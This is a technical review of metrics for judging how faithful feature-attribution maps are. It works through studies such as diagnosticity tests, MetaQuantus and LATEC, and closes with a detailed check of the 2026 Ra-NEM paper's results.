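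The experiment used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and scored attributions for all 10,000 test images. The attribution methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation). An edge detector, which ignores the network, was included for comparison. The two metrics were AOPC and the faithfulness correlation. AOPC is the average fall in output as up to 100 pixels are removed, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored. The faithfulness correlation was computed by removing 100 pixels individually. Removed pixels were replaced with either the mean colour of the data set or random colours.

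| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, without the edge detector | Random colours, without the edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All of these values are well below 0.65. The highest, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which ranks near the bottom on most images. Without it, the highest value is 0.37. If only two methods were being compared, an alpha of 0.37 would mean that the same method ranked higher on 80 per cent of images, and an alpha of 0.04 would mean that it did so on 60 per cent.

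Tomsett and colleagues conclude that an average score is a poor guide to which method will do best on a new image. Their conclusion follows from their results, and it matters to a doctor looking at one scan. It is less of a problem for a table of average scores, because the averages over 10,000 images were very precise.

Low agreement can occur even when the metric isn't noisy, because one method may really be more faithful on some images than on others. Scores did vary with the subject of the image. Maps for pictures of frogs generally scored better than others when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, and worse when the least relevant were. Scoring the same map twice would help to separate noise from real variation. The researchers left out this retest because their network and attribution methods always give the same result. But scores can still change between runs if the metric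 uses random replacement colours or samples sets of features.

### Real attributions against random ones

A metric should at least rank a real attribution above random numbers. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) turns this into a score called diagnosticity, the probability that a metric ranks attribution u above attribution v, given that u is more faithful. Since nobody has pairs whose true order is known, the paper takes u from a real method and fills v with random numbers.

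They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text collections and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network. The real attributions came from LIME, occlusion, gradients and integrated gradients. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
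| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Class changes when the top word goes | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric appears to do far worse than random guessing, mostly because of ties. It can only be 0 or 1, and removing one word seldom changes the predicted class, so two attributions often get the same score, which counts as a failure. The metric therefore gives little information about most texts, but this doesn't mean that it scores the wrong attribution higher.

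Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did about as well as any other metric and needed few runs. The small number of runs is a strong reason to use them, but the order of the top metrics is less certain. They prove that the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true value if the random attribution is actually the better one in at most a fraction ε of pairs. They assume that ε is small but don't measure it. Comprehensiveness leads monotonicity by 3.4 percentage points on BERT, and both figures could be off by ε, so the proof guarantees that order only if ε is below about 1.7 per cent.

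The result for monotonicity also seems to contradict Zhou and Shah, who found that random rankings beat every real method on it. But the formulas differ: Zhou and Shah correlated the outputs with the words' positions in the ranking, while Chan and colleagues used the attribution values. Suppose four words have attributions of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the matching outputs are 0.90, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35. The correlation is 0.99 with values but only 0.4 with ranks, because ranking removes the dominant word's extra weight. This difference probably explains at least part of the conflict, and it means a diagnosticity result for one version of a metric doesn't carry over to another version with the same name.

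Random numbers are also an easy baseline to beat. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, an edge detector had one of the best scores when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, although it doesn't use the network at all. It gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little that the classifier needs. A tester should therefore include controls that ignore the model but have some structure, such as an edge detector or the solid rectangle that scored well on ROAR.

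For images, some common metrics barely pass the easy version of the test. Cohen and colleagues scored real methods and random maps using several kinds of pixel replacement. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then measured how far the average real method scored from the random maps.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
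| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Their inpainting metric | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, blur and the mean colour separated real maps from random ones about as well as the new metric did.

The distance formula takes an absolute value, so a metric that scored random maps above every real method would also get credit for separating them. Rescaling also hides the size of the original differences, since scores of 0.500 and 0.502 become 0 and 1.

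Part of the new metric's advantage also comes from the weight it gives each success, not from the inpainting. The weight is based on the top pixels in the repainted picture's map for the new class. It is the share of those pixels that either lie in the repainted area or are also top pixels in the original picture's map for the same class. If each random map is drawn independently and the tester repaints a fraction p of the picture, the weight averages 1 − (1 − p)². When p is 10 per cent, the average is 0.19, so a random map loses about four fifths of its credit even when repainting its pixels had the intended effect. Cohen and colleagues found that the methods' scores were closer together without the weight.

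In their user study, 22 people made 656 choices between two maps of the same picture, one scored higher by the new metric and the other by an older metric. People overwhelmingly chose the map that the new metric scored higher, and they agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.79). But they were picking the map that best fitted the picture and the label, and on that basis they would probably prefer a compact Grad-CAM blob to a scattered SmoothGrad map, whichever was more faithful.

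### Agreement between metrics

Chan and colleagues give an example of two metrics that contradict each other. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's attribution ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on the share of words removed before the class changes.

Two metrics can disagree like this even when both work correctly. Suppose f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.15c + 0.05d, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0. Map X ranks the features a, b, d, c, and map Y ranks them b, a, c, d. Removing the top-ranked feature lowers the output to 0.5 for X and 0.7 for Y, so X scores better. Removing the bottom-ranked feature lowers it to 0.85 for X and 0.95 for Y, so Y scores better. The results differ because the first test depends only on the top-ranked feature, which X identifies correctly, and the second depends only on the bottom-ranked feature, which Y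 identifies correctly.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, sort metrics by whether they test the top of the attribution ranking, the bottom or the whole map. They scored 14 attribution methods on eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The metrics seemed to measure different things, and results on one collection did not necessarily hold on another. A version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT did not always beat plain DeepLIFT, which takes much less computation.

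*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* expresses eight published metrics in one common formula. It argues that faithfulness is a single relation between model and explanation, but that metrics disagree because the relation is incompletely specified and each metric's designer has to fill in the missing details. On this view, a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is incomplete without the name of the metric.

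Some disagreement is only noise, however. Sensitivity-n, which correlates summed attributions with changes in output, usually relies on about 100 random sets of pixels, a tiny sample for a photograph of 50,000 pixels. Gevaert and colleagues removed whole segments of the picture instead, and found that this gave a clearer signal on large images. A standard result in psychological testing shows how much noise can matter. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of two metrics with their own retests, the correlation between the metrics can be expected to reach at most

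√(r₁ · r₂).

Two metrics with retest correlations of 0.5 would therefore correlate at no more than about 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

Correlations across images can also mislead in the other direction. Tomsett and colleagues computed AOPC twice for each test image, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. Across images, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They list these correlations among the signs that the metrics have little in common. But a high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels go first and bad when the least relevant do, so a positive correlation means that images on which SHAP did well by one test tended to be those on which it did badly by the other. The likely reason is that the network's confidence in some images drops sharply whichever pixels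 are removed, which raises both scores. Subtracting each image's score for a random order before computing the correlation would remove most of this effect.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison, called LATEC, of 17 attribution methods using 20 metrics on photographs, 3D medical scans and point clouds. For each method, they tested whether its ranks from metrics of the same kind (faithfulness, stability or simplicity of the map) were closer together than random ranks. On images, the ranks passed this test in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, but in a large majority for three SHAP-like methods. The 27 per cent figure somewhat understates how far the metrics agree, because a test on eleven ranks or fewer will often miss real agreement.

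On images, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first of 17 methods on sufficiency but eleventh or lower on each of the ten other faithfulness metrics. A variant that uses attention weights ranked first on three of the metrics and last on sufficiency. An author could present either method as the best available by reporting one well-chosen metric.

Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how widely the ranks vary. Reporting the spread is useful, but the average is harder to defend because it counts similar metrics several times. Pixel flipping, region perturbation and deletion all track the model's output as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so together they outweigh a metric that tests something different. The paper also describes expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, as consistently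 among the top methods for faithfulness and stability, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle.

LATEC also shows that agreement between metrics doesn't make them reliable. The three simplicity metrics gave almost the same rankings, yet they rated the compact maps of the Grad-CAM family as more complex than speckled ones. Klein and colleagues trace this to the formulas, which treat each pixel separately and so rate a few isolated dots as simpler than one solid region. On the 3D scans, three of the eleven faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically, and much of that ranking follows the order in which the table lists the methods. Software that breaks ties by position would produce this pattern if most of the scores were tied. Perfect agreement between metrics is therefore a reason to check the raw scores.

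### Models with planted answers

Planted answers can also test a metric, since a good metric should rank attribution methods in the same order as the planted answers do. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, for example, comprehensiveness ranked LIME above SHAP on ordinary reviews, but SHAP found more of the planted words when the label depended on swapped common words.

Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained networks to name either the object or the scene. A good attribution should give the object's known location more weight for an object classifier than for a scene classifier. The test can only compare these weights, not say what either should be, because nobody knows which parts of the object the network used. Gevaert and colleagues left the test out of their benchmark because it works only with that dataset.

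One test gives an ordinary network an image in which the cause of the prediction is known. It adds an adversarial patch, a small square of pixels computed to make the network change its prediction. If the prediction changes when the patch is added, the patch is responsible. The metric, impact coverage, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the patch contains and divides the number that fall inside the patch by the total number of pixels in the patch, the top-ranked set, or both. If half of the top-ranked pixels fall inside the patch, the score is one third. However, the network may respond to only part of the patch, and a faithful map would then score lower for leaving out the rest.

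The greater difficulty is that researchers can plant only some kinds of reasoning in a model. A pasted object, a patch or an added word is a single cue in a single place. Tomsett and colleagues tried something harder, generating pictures from rules used in tests of human visual reasoning. They could obtain correct maps only for very simple models, and the results did not reliably predict how the metrics behaved on more complex ones.

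Planting a cue also doesn't determine how the network uses it. Suppose every picture in one class has a red dot and a blue dot, and no other picture has either. A network can identify that class perfectly using either dot or both. If it uses only the red dot, scoring against an answer key that marks both would penalise a correct map. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, make the general point that planted labels may not match how the model decides, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would provide true ones.

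### Disturbing the model and the input

Hedström and colleagues therefore test metrics without any answer key. Their framework, MetaQuantus, assumes that a good metric should hardly react to a trivial disturbance and should react strongly to a severe one. It has three steps:

1. Disturb either the image or the network's weights. A disturbance is minor if the predicted class stays the same, and disruptive if it changes. For images, the examples they give are noise of at most 0.001 per pixel and noise of up to 1. For weights, they multiply each by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 or 2.
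2. Recompute the attributions and their scores, and compare them with the originals. One comparison uses a statistical test of whether the scores have shifted. The other looks at order: after a minor disturbance, how often each method keeps its rank, and after a disruptive one, how often the score gets worse.
3. Average the four results, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

They applied this to ten metrics. The table gives the averages over image and weight disturbances for eight of them.

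| Metric | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (a removal curve) | 0.698 | 0.626 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.540 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.649 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.615 | 0.741 |
| Randomised weights | 0.697 | 0.583 |
| Comparison with the map for another class | 0.604 | 0.666 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Share of attribution inside the object's outline or box | 0.580 | 0.552 |

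As a baseline for these numbers, Hedström and colleagues built a dummy metric that returns the same scores whatever the model, image or attribution. It scored 1 for ignoring minor disturbances and 0 for reacting to disruptive ones, an average of 0.5. The faithfulness correlation scored below 0.5 on ImageNet. When they disturbed the weights on MNIST, the pointing game got exactly the same four results as the dummy. They attribute this to the boxes around the objects, which can be so large that almost any map scores well.

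The most worrying result is that minor disturbances change how the metrics rank attribution methods. The ImageNet test compared three methods, so a metric that ranked them at random would keep each method's rank a third of the time. The faithfulness correlation kept it 34 per cent of the time when the images were disturbed and 33 per cent when the weights were. Pixel flipping kept it about 71 per cent of the time. On MNIST, with six methods and a chance level of 17 per cent, the faithfulness correlation kept it 19 per cent of the time and pixel flipping about 30 per cent. Both metrics filled removed pixels with random values, and the faithfulness correlation also samples random sets of pixels, so some of this instability would probably appear on a second run with no disturbance, and more samples might remove it.

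One fault of the framework is that it counts the p-value from its statistical test towards a metric's mark. That p-value averages about ½ when harmless noise raises the metric's scores as often as it lowers them. Only a metric whose scores don't change can get a p-value of 1, so a sensible metric will tend to get a lower mark on this test than the dummy metric.

The requirement that scores get worse after a severe disturbance is also doubtful. For example, scrambling the weights of f = 0.9a + 0.1b might turn it into 0.2a + 0.8b. With both inputs at 1, gradient times input changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), and both attributions are correct. A valid faithfulness metric should give both a perfect score, but MetaQuantus would penalise the metric because its score did not get worse. Max-sensitivity may have been penalised in a similar way. With scrambled weights on ImageNet, its scores changed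 strongly but got worse only 2 per cent of the time, which suggests that the maps had become more stable.

How the metrics compare also depends on the data set, although Hedström and colleagues describe the comparison as generally consistent. On ImageNet, the metric that randomises weights ranked above the one that compares with another class, but on MNIST it ranked below. The two metrics that use an object's location also swapped places. The choice of attribution methods mattered less. With different sets of two to four methods, the error bars of paired metrics mostly did not overlap.

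They also used the framework to tune the faithfulness correlation, trying three replacement values and four sizes of pixel set. Replacing 102 pixels at a time with the mean colour scored best, though all twelve combinations had similar scores. This kind of tuning finds the most consistent setting, but it can't show whether the mean colour is the right replacement, because a setting that consistently measured the wrong thing would score just as well.

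## Choose and report metrics, with a worked check of a 2026 paper

A reliable metric can still be wrong for the purpose. A bank that tells an applicant why it refused a loan makes a different claim from a developer who says a classifier relies on snow. Before choosing a metric, it helps to write the claim as a plain sentence and ask which change to the input could show that it is false.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* splits a metric into the choices this involves: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, what response from the model counts in the attribution's favour, and how the tester combines the results into one number. Applied to common claims, the scheme looks like this:

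| Claim | Altered inputs | What counts in its favour | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction depended on these features | Those features removed | The output falls | Comprehensiveness, deletion |
| These features were enough for the prediction | Only those features kept | The output stays high | Sufficiency, insertion |
| The output is sensitive to these features | Noise added to those features | The output moves in either direction | Prediction gap on important features |
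| Each number predicts the size of an effect | Random perturbations | The predicted and actual changes match | Infidelity |
| Larger totals go with larger effects | Random sets of features removed | The totals and the changes rise together | Faithfulness correlation |

Small differences between rows can matter. Comprehensiveness and the prediction gap both disturb the top-ranked features, but the prediction gap ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a map ranks a word highly because it is strong evidence against the prediction. Removing the word raises the output, which costs the map marks on comprehensiveness, while disturbing it earns marks on the prediction gap. Whoever uses the map has to decide whether "important" includes evidence against. (The scheme leaves out retraining tests such as ROAR, because they change the model as well as the input.)

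### One model, three winners

The paper proves that these choices can reverse a ranking. Its example is a four-feature model that outputs 20 when all features are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses those single removals, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each map's top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
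|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best on one metric, and the map with perfect infidelity scores worst on the other two. This happens because features 3 and 4 can largely stand in for each other. Removing either alone lowers the model's output by 2 or 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The first map predicts a fall of only 3 when both are removed, so an infidelity test that removed pairs would not have given it a perfect score. The model is a reasonable one, since adding a feature never lowers its output. A constructed example can't show how often such reversals happen, but the large comparison by Klein and colleagues found plenty of disagreement on real networks.

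### What a credit-denial notice needs

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related columns into factors such as credit history, then switches factors between the applicant's values and those of an approved reference profile to compute a Shapley value for each factor. The factors with the largest values are given as the reasons.

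*Navigating Disagreement* shows that, for a notice of fixed length, this choice always maximises a version of the faithfulness correlation that samples sets of factors using SHAP's weights. A top score on that metric would therefore be no evidence for the procedure, and the same is true of any metric that a method can optimise. Anyone defending the procedure would need to justify the metric itself.

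The setting does justify one choice, a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it and should show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo illustration instead used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor, although the procedure allows other profiles. The rules give weaker support for a reference near the threshold, because one of their two example methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants.

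How to treat interactions is still an open question. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the interacting factors 2 each, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

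Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case. But if two bad factors each trigger the same penalty, this ranking would give neither any credit, just as occlusion gives none to either input of max(a, b). The paper doesn't choose between the rules, and it leaves what should count as success and how to combine the results for later work.

### How much room authors have

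After choosing a metric, an author has to choose its settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* tested how much those choices can change a result. It compared layer-wise relevance propagation, the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP using the area under a removal curve, where lower is better. It used 18 set-ups, all based on common practice, which combined three step sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise and a blur), and attributions with or without rescaling.

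On MNIST, with uniform noise as the replacement, the gradient ranked first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation last with 25.19. With a blur instead, layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first with 19.31, and the gradient scored 22.96. On a collection of small chest X-rays, a search through the set-ups found, for each of the three methods, one that ranked it first. The ranking was harder to manipulate on ImageNet, where the gradient stayed first in every published result, although one set-up cut its lead over Kernel SHAP from 3.8 to 0.5.

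ImageNet scores fell by more than two thirds when the search looked for each method's best set-up. Some of that fall comes from how the area is calculated. The published areas seem to count each removal step as one unit, so larger steps give a smaller area regardless of the attribution map.

The proposed remedy is to average each method's rank over all the set-ups. This stops authors from picking the most flattering set-up, but they still decide which ones to include. The published averages also need correcting. With three methods, a rank on the paper's scale can only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, yet layer-wise relevance propagation has an average of 0.26 on ImageNet with a standard deviation of 0.00. That standard deviation means its ranks were all the same, so the average should be one of those three values.

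Scores that compare a map with a marked region also depend on the threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured the overlap between seven methods' maps and the outlines of skin lesions in 500 photographs. LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, with an overlap of 0.157 at both. The overlap fell from 0.278 to 0.148 for XRAI, which scores whole regions, and from 0.090 to 0.020 for plain integrated gradients, because few pixels in their maps have values above 0.7.

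Aksoy recommends the area under the overlap curve for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, which ranks XRAI first and LIME second. This is better than using one arbitrary threshold, but the area still depends on how a method's values are distributed. Taking the square root of every value leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but would probably improve the area for integrated gradients, whose overlap is higher at low thresholds. Aksoy also reports that LIME's area is 10 per cent below its overlap at any single threshold, but this is only because the thresholds span 0.9, which makes the area 0.9 × 0.1565, or 0.141. Whatever the threshold, overlap with a lesion measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

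### What papers report, and what they should

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evaluations in 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples, 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent included a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of the papers in that last group, about 16, involved experts in the subject.

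Nauta and colleagues also sorted the measurements by which of twelve properties they tested. Seventy-three papers, about 40 per cent of those that measured anything, tested only one. Often that property was agreement with existing knowledge, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The share of papers with measurements rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent. The counts cover every kind of explanation and end before many of the criticisms in this literature appeared. Sarpong and Commey wrote in 2026 that tests with experts doing real tasks remain rare.

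More measurement does not help much if everyone optimizes the same metric. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten systems from a public leaderboard for question answering, where each system must also pick out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores these sentences by comparing them with ones that people marked. The scores agreed poorly with crowd workers' ratings and became less informative the more researchers used them. The study examined how good explanations seem to people, not whether they are faithful, so it is a warning about leaderboards but not direct evidence about removal scores.

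The guidelines for the Quantus toolkit recommend reading the paper that introduced a metric, finding out how the metric's settings affect the result, and including a random attribution to check that the metric works on the model and data being used. They advise against relying on any single metric. They also warn that the original authors have not verified the toolkit's versions of their metrics, and that published descriptions often omit the code, the settings or even the formula. A paper should therefore name the software that produced its scores.

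Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they offer as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard. Seven items describe the attribution:

- the model, and exactly which of its outputs the attribution explains
- what counts as a feature, and any processing of the values before display
- the baseline
- how the method treats absent features
- the path or sampling scheme
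- the axioms it satisfies
- the sample size, random seeds and remaining error

The other three ask for a randomisation test, at least one faithfulness and one stability metric, and the known weaknesses that apply.

One of their filled-in examples shows the limits of a checklist. It describes SHAP values for a credit-risk model with 14 columns, computed using 1,000 reference rows, and includes a useful warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It gives an infidelity of 0.012 under small random noise as evidence of faithfulness. But SHAP values give the effect of a whole feature, while infidelity under small noise is designed for attributions that give an effect per unit. The example also gives no score for an all-zero map, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. It has no stability score either, although the checklist includes one.

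The checklist also covers the attribution in more detail than the test. To interpret a removal score, a reader needs the metric's own baseline, step size, stopping point and order of removal, along with the score for a random order and the uncertainty of the difference between methods. The reader also needs to know whether the authors fixed these settings before they saw the results.

### Ra-NEM: training on the test

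*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduced Ra-NEM, a method openly trained on a removal score. The classifier stays fixed while a second network learns to produce an attribution map from the classifier's internal activations in one pass. For each training image, the software draws a random number k, keeps the k top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. It then adjusts the second network so that the classifier gives the altered image a higher probability of belonging to the class it predicted for the intact image. Every k is equally likely, so the average of that probability over k is the area under the insertion curve.

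The test score is the insertion area on a blurred canvas minus the deletion area with zeros, so higher is better. The insertion half is part of the training objective, measured on new images. How much the deletion half overlaps with training depends on the order in which pixels are removed. Deletion normally removes the top-ranked pixels first, but the paper's formula removes the lowest-ranked first, which is the insertion curve read backwards. Møller and colleagues use this formula to derive that optimising one curve optimises the other. If the experiments follow the formula, Ra-NEM trained on the entire test score, but if they follow the usual definition, training did not directly target the deletion half.

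These are the scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT). Two other methods, Grad-SHAP and the plain gradient, had lower averages.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
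| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

The table supports the claim that Ra-NEM has the best average on this score. Ra-NEM was trained for this test, so that result is less surprising than its fifth place on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that the second network sometimes highlights the wrong area because it only predicts a map and doesn't check it against the classifier's output.

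### Ra-NEM under other replacements

Training used zeros, a blur and random noise, which include both replacements in the main test. Møller and colleagues cite *From Flexibility to Manipulation* and respond with an extra test on ConvNeXt, using one replacement at a time for both halves of the score:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
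| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM leads every time, but it was trained with all three replacements. A version trained only with noise provides better evidence. It scored 0.465 on the main ConvNeXt test, which uses zeros and a blur, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three. Ra-NEM's lead therefore doesn't depend on having seen the test's replacements in training. Nobody has yet tried it with mean colours, inpainting or patches from other photographs.

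The paper says that the ranking is stable across replacements, and within this table it is. But RISE is ahead of integrated gradients in every row here, while in the main ConvNeXt results integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253. Only first place is the same in both sets of results. Mixing a blur for insertion with zeros for deletion may have caused the switch between RISE and integrated gradients.

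### How firm the margins are

Some of the leads are less secure than they look in the table of averages. The paper reports highly significant differences, but the notes to its tables exclude from this claim the runners-up on two networks, RISE on ResNet50 and integrated gradients on the transformer. ConvNeXt is therefore the only network on which the paper claims a significant lead over second place. The text gives that lead over NEMt as 0.095, but the scores in the table are 0.468 and 0.440, a difference of 0.028.

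Møller and colleagues also trained Ra-NEM for ResNet50 five more times with the same settings. The scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main table. Every run still beat RISE's 0.568, by 0.013 to 0.034. With a smaller training budget of one random k per image instead of six, Ra-NEM scored 0.520, below both RISE and IBA.

The paper compares a broad range of methods, but not all of them suit the test. NEMt, Ra-NEM's predecessor, and Smooth Pixel Mask look for a small set of sufficient pixels and don't try to rank the rest, as the paper acknowledges, but a removal curve still scores them on that ranking.

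Another comparison adds FORgrad, a filter that removes fine-grained noise from gradient maps. The paper's table is labelled ResNet50, but its unfiltered scores are averages over all four networks. Integrated gradients, for example, is listed at 0.374 instead of its ResNet50 score of 0.397. Ra-NEM's 0.607 is for ResNet50 alone. If the filtered scores are also averages, the 0.407 for filtered integrated gradients should be compared with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494. If they are for ResNet50, the filter made two of the three gradient methods worse. Ra-NEM scores higher either way, but we can't tell from the table how much the filter helps.

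None of the comparisons includes a random map. A random map could easily score above zero on this metric, because a half-blurred photograph keeps more evidence than a half-blackened one. Without the random map's score, it is hard to say whether a lead of 0.039 is large.

### What the other metrics add

Three further measures differ from the training objective to varying degrees. The most similar is the share of the image that has to be replaced with zeros before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this share was 16.8 per cent for Ra-NEM, 24.2 for RISE and 31.3 for integrated gradients. On ConvNeXt, it was 21.2, 43.8 and 53.2 per cent respectively. These are large gains for Ra-NEM, but the test omits VGG16, where Ra-NEM did badly, and NEMt, the runner-up on ConvNeXt.

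Stability was measured as the average change in the map under small noise, so lower is better. Ra-NEM averaged 0.152 and IBA 0.189, but IBA has no score for the transformer, on which Ra-NEM did best. On the three networks they share, Ra-NEM averaged 0.184 and IBA 0.189, which is close to a tie on 100 images. Ra-NEM came third on two of those networks, so the claim that it is the most robust method depends mainly on its transformer score.

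Ra-NEM also passes the randomisation test. The rank correlation between its maps before and after scrambling the classifier's weights averaged 0.051. Scrambling the weights changes the classifier's activations, which are the second network's only input, so the map was almost bound to change.

The speed claim is the best supported. Ra-NEM takes about 0.004 seconds per image, and RISE takes 12.8. Training Ra-NEM for ResNet50 took 700 seconds, so Ra-NEM takes less total time than RISE after about 55 images.

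Ra-NEM trains by switching single pixels on and off, so it may have learned quirks of the classifier, and none of these results rules that out. Testing it on images with a planted cue, as Zhou and Shah did with text for their own search, would help settle this.
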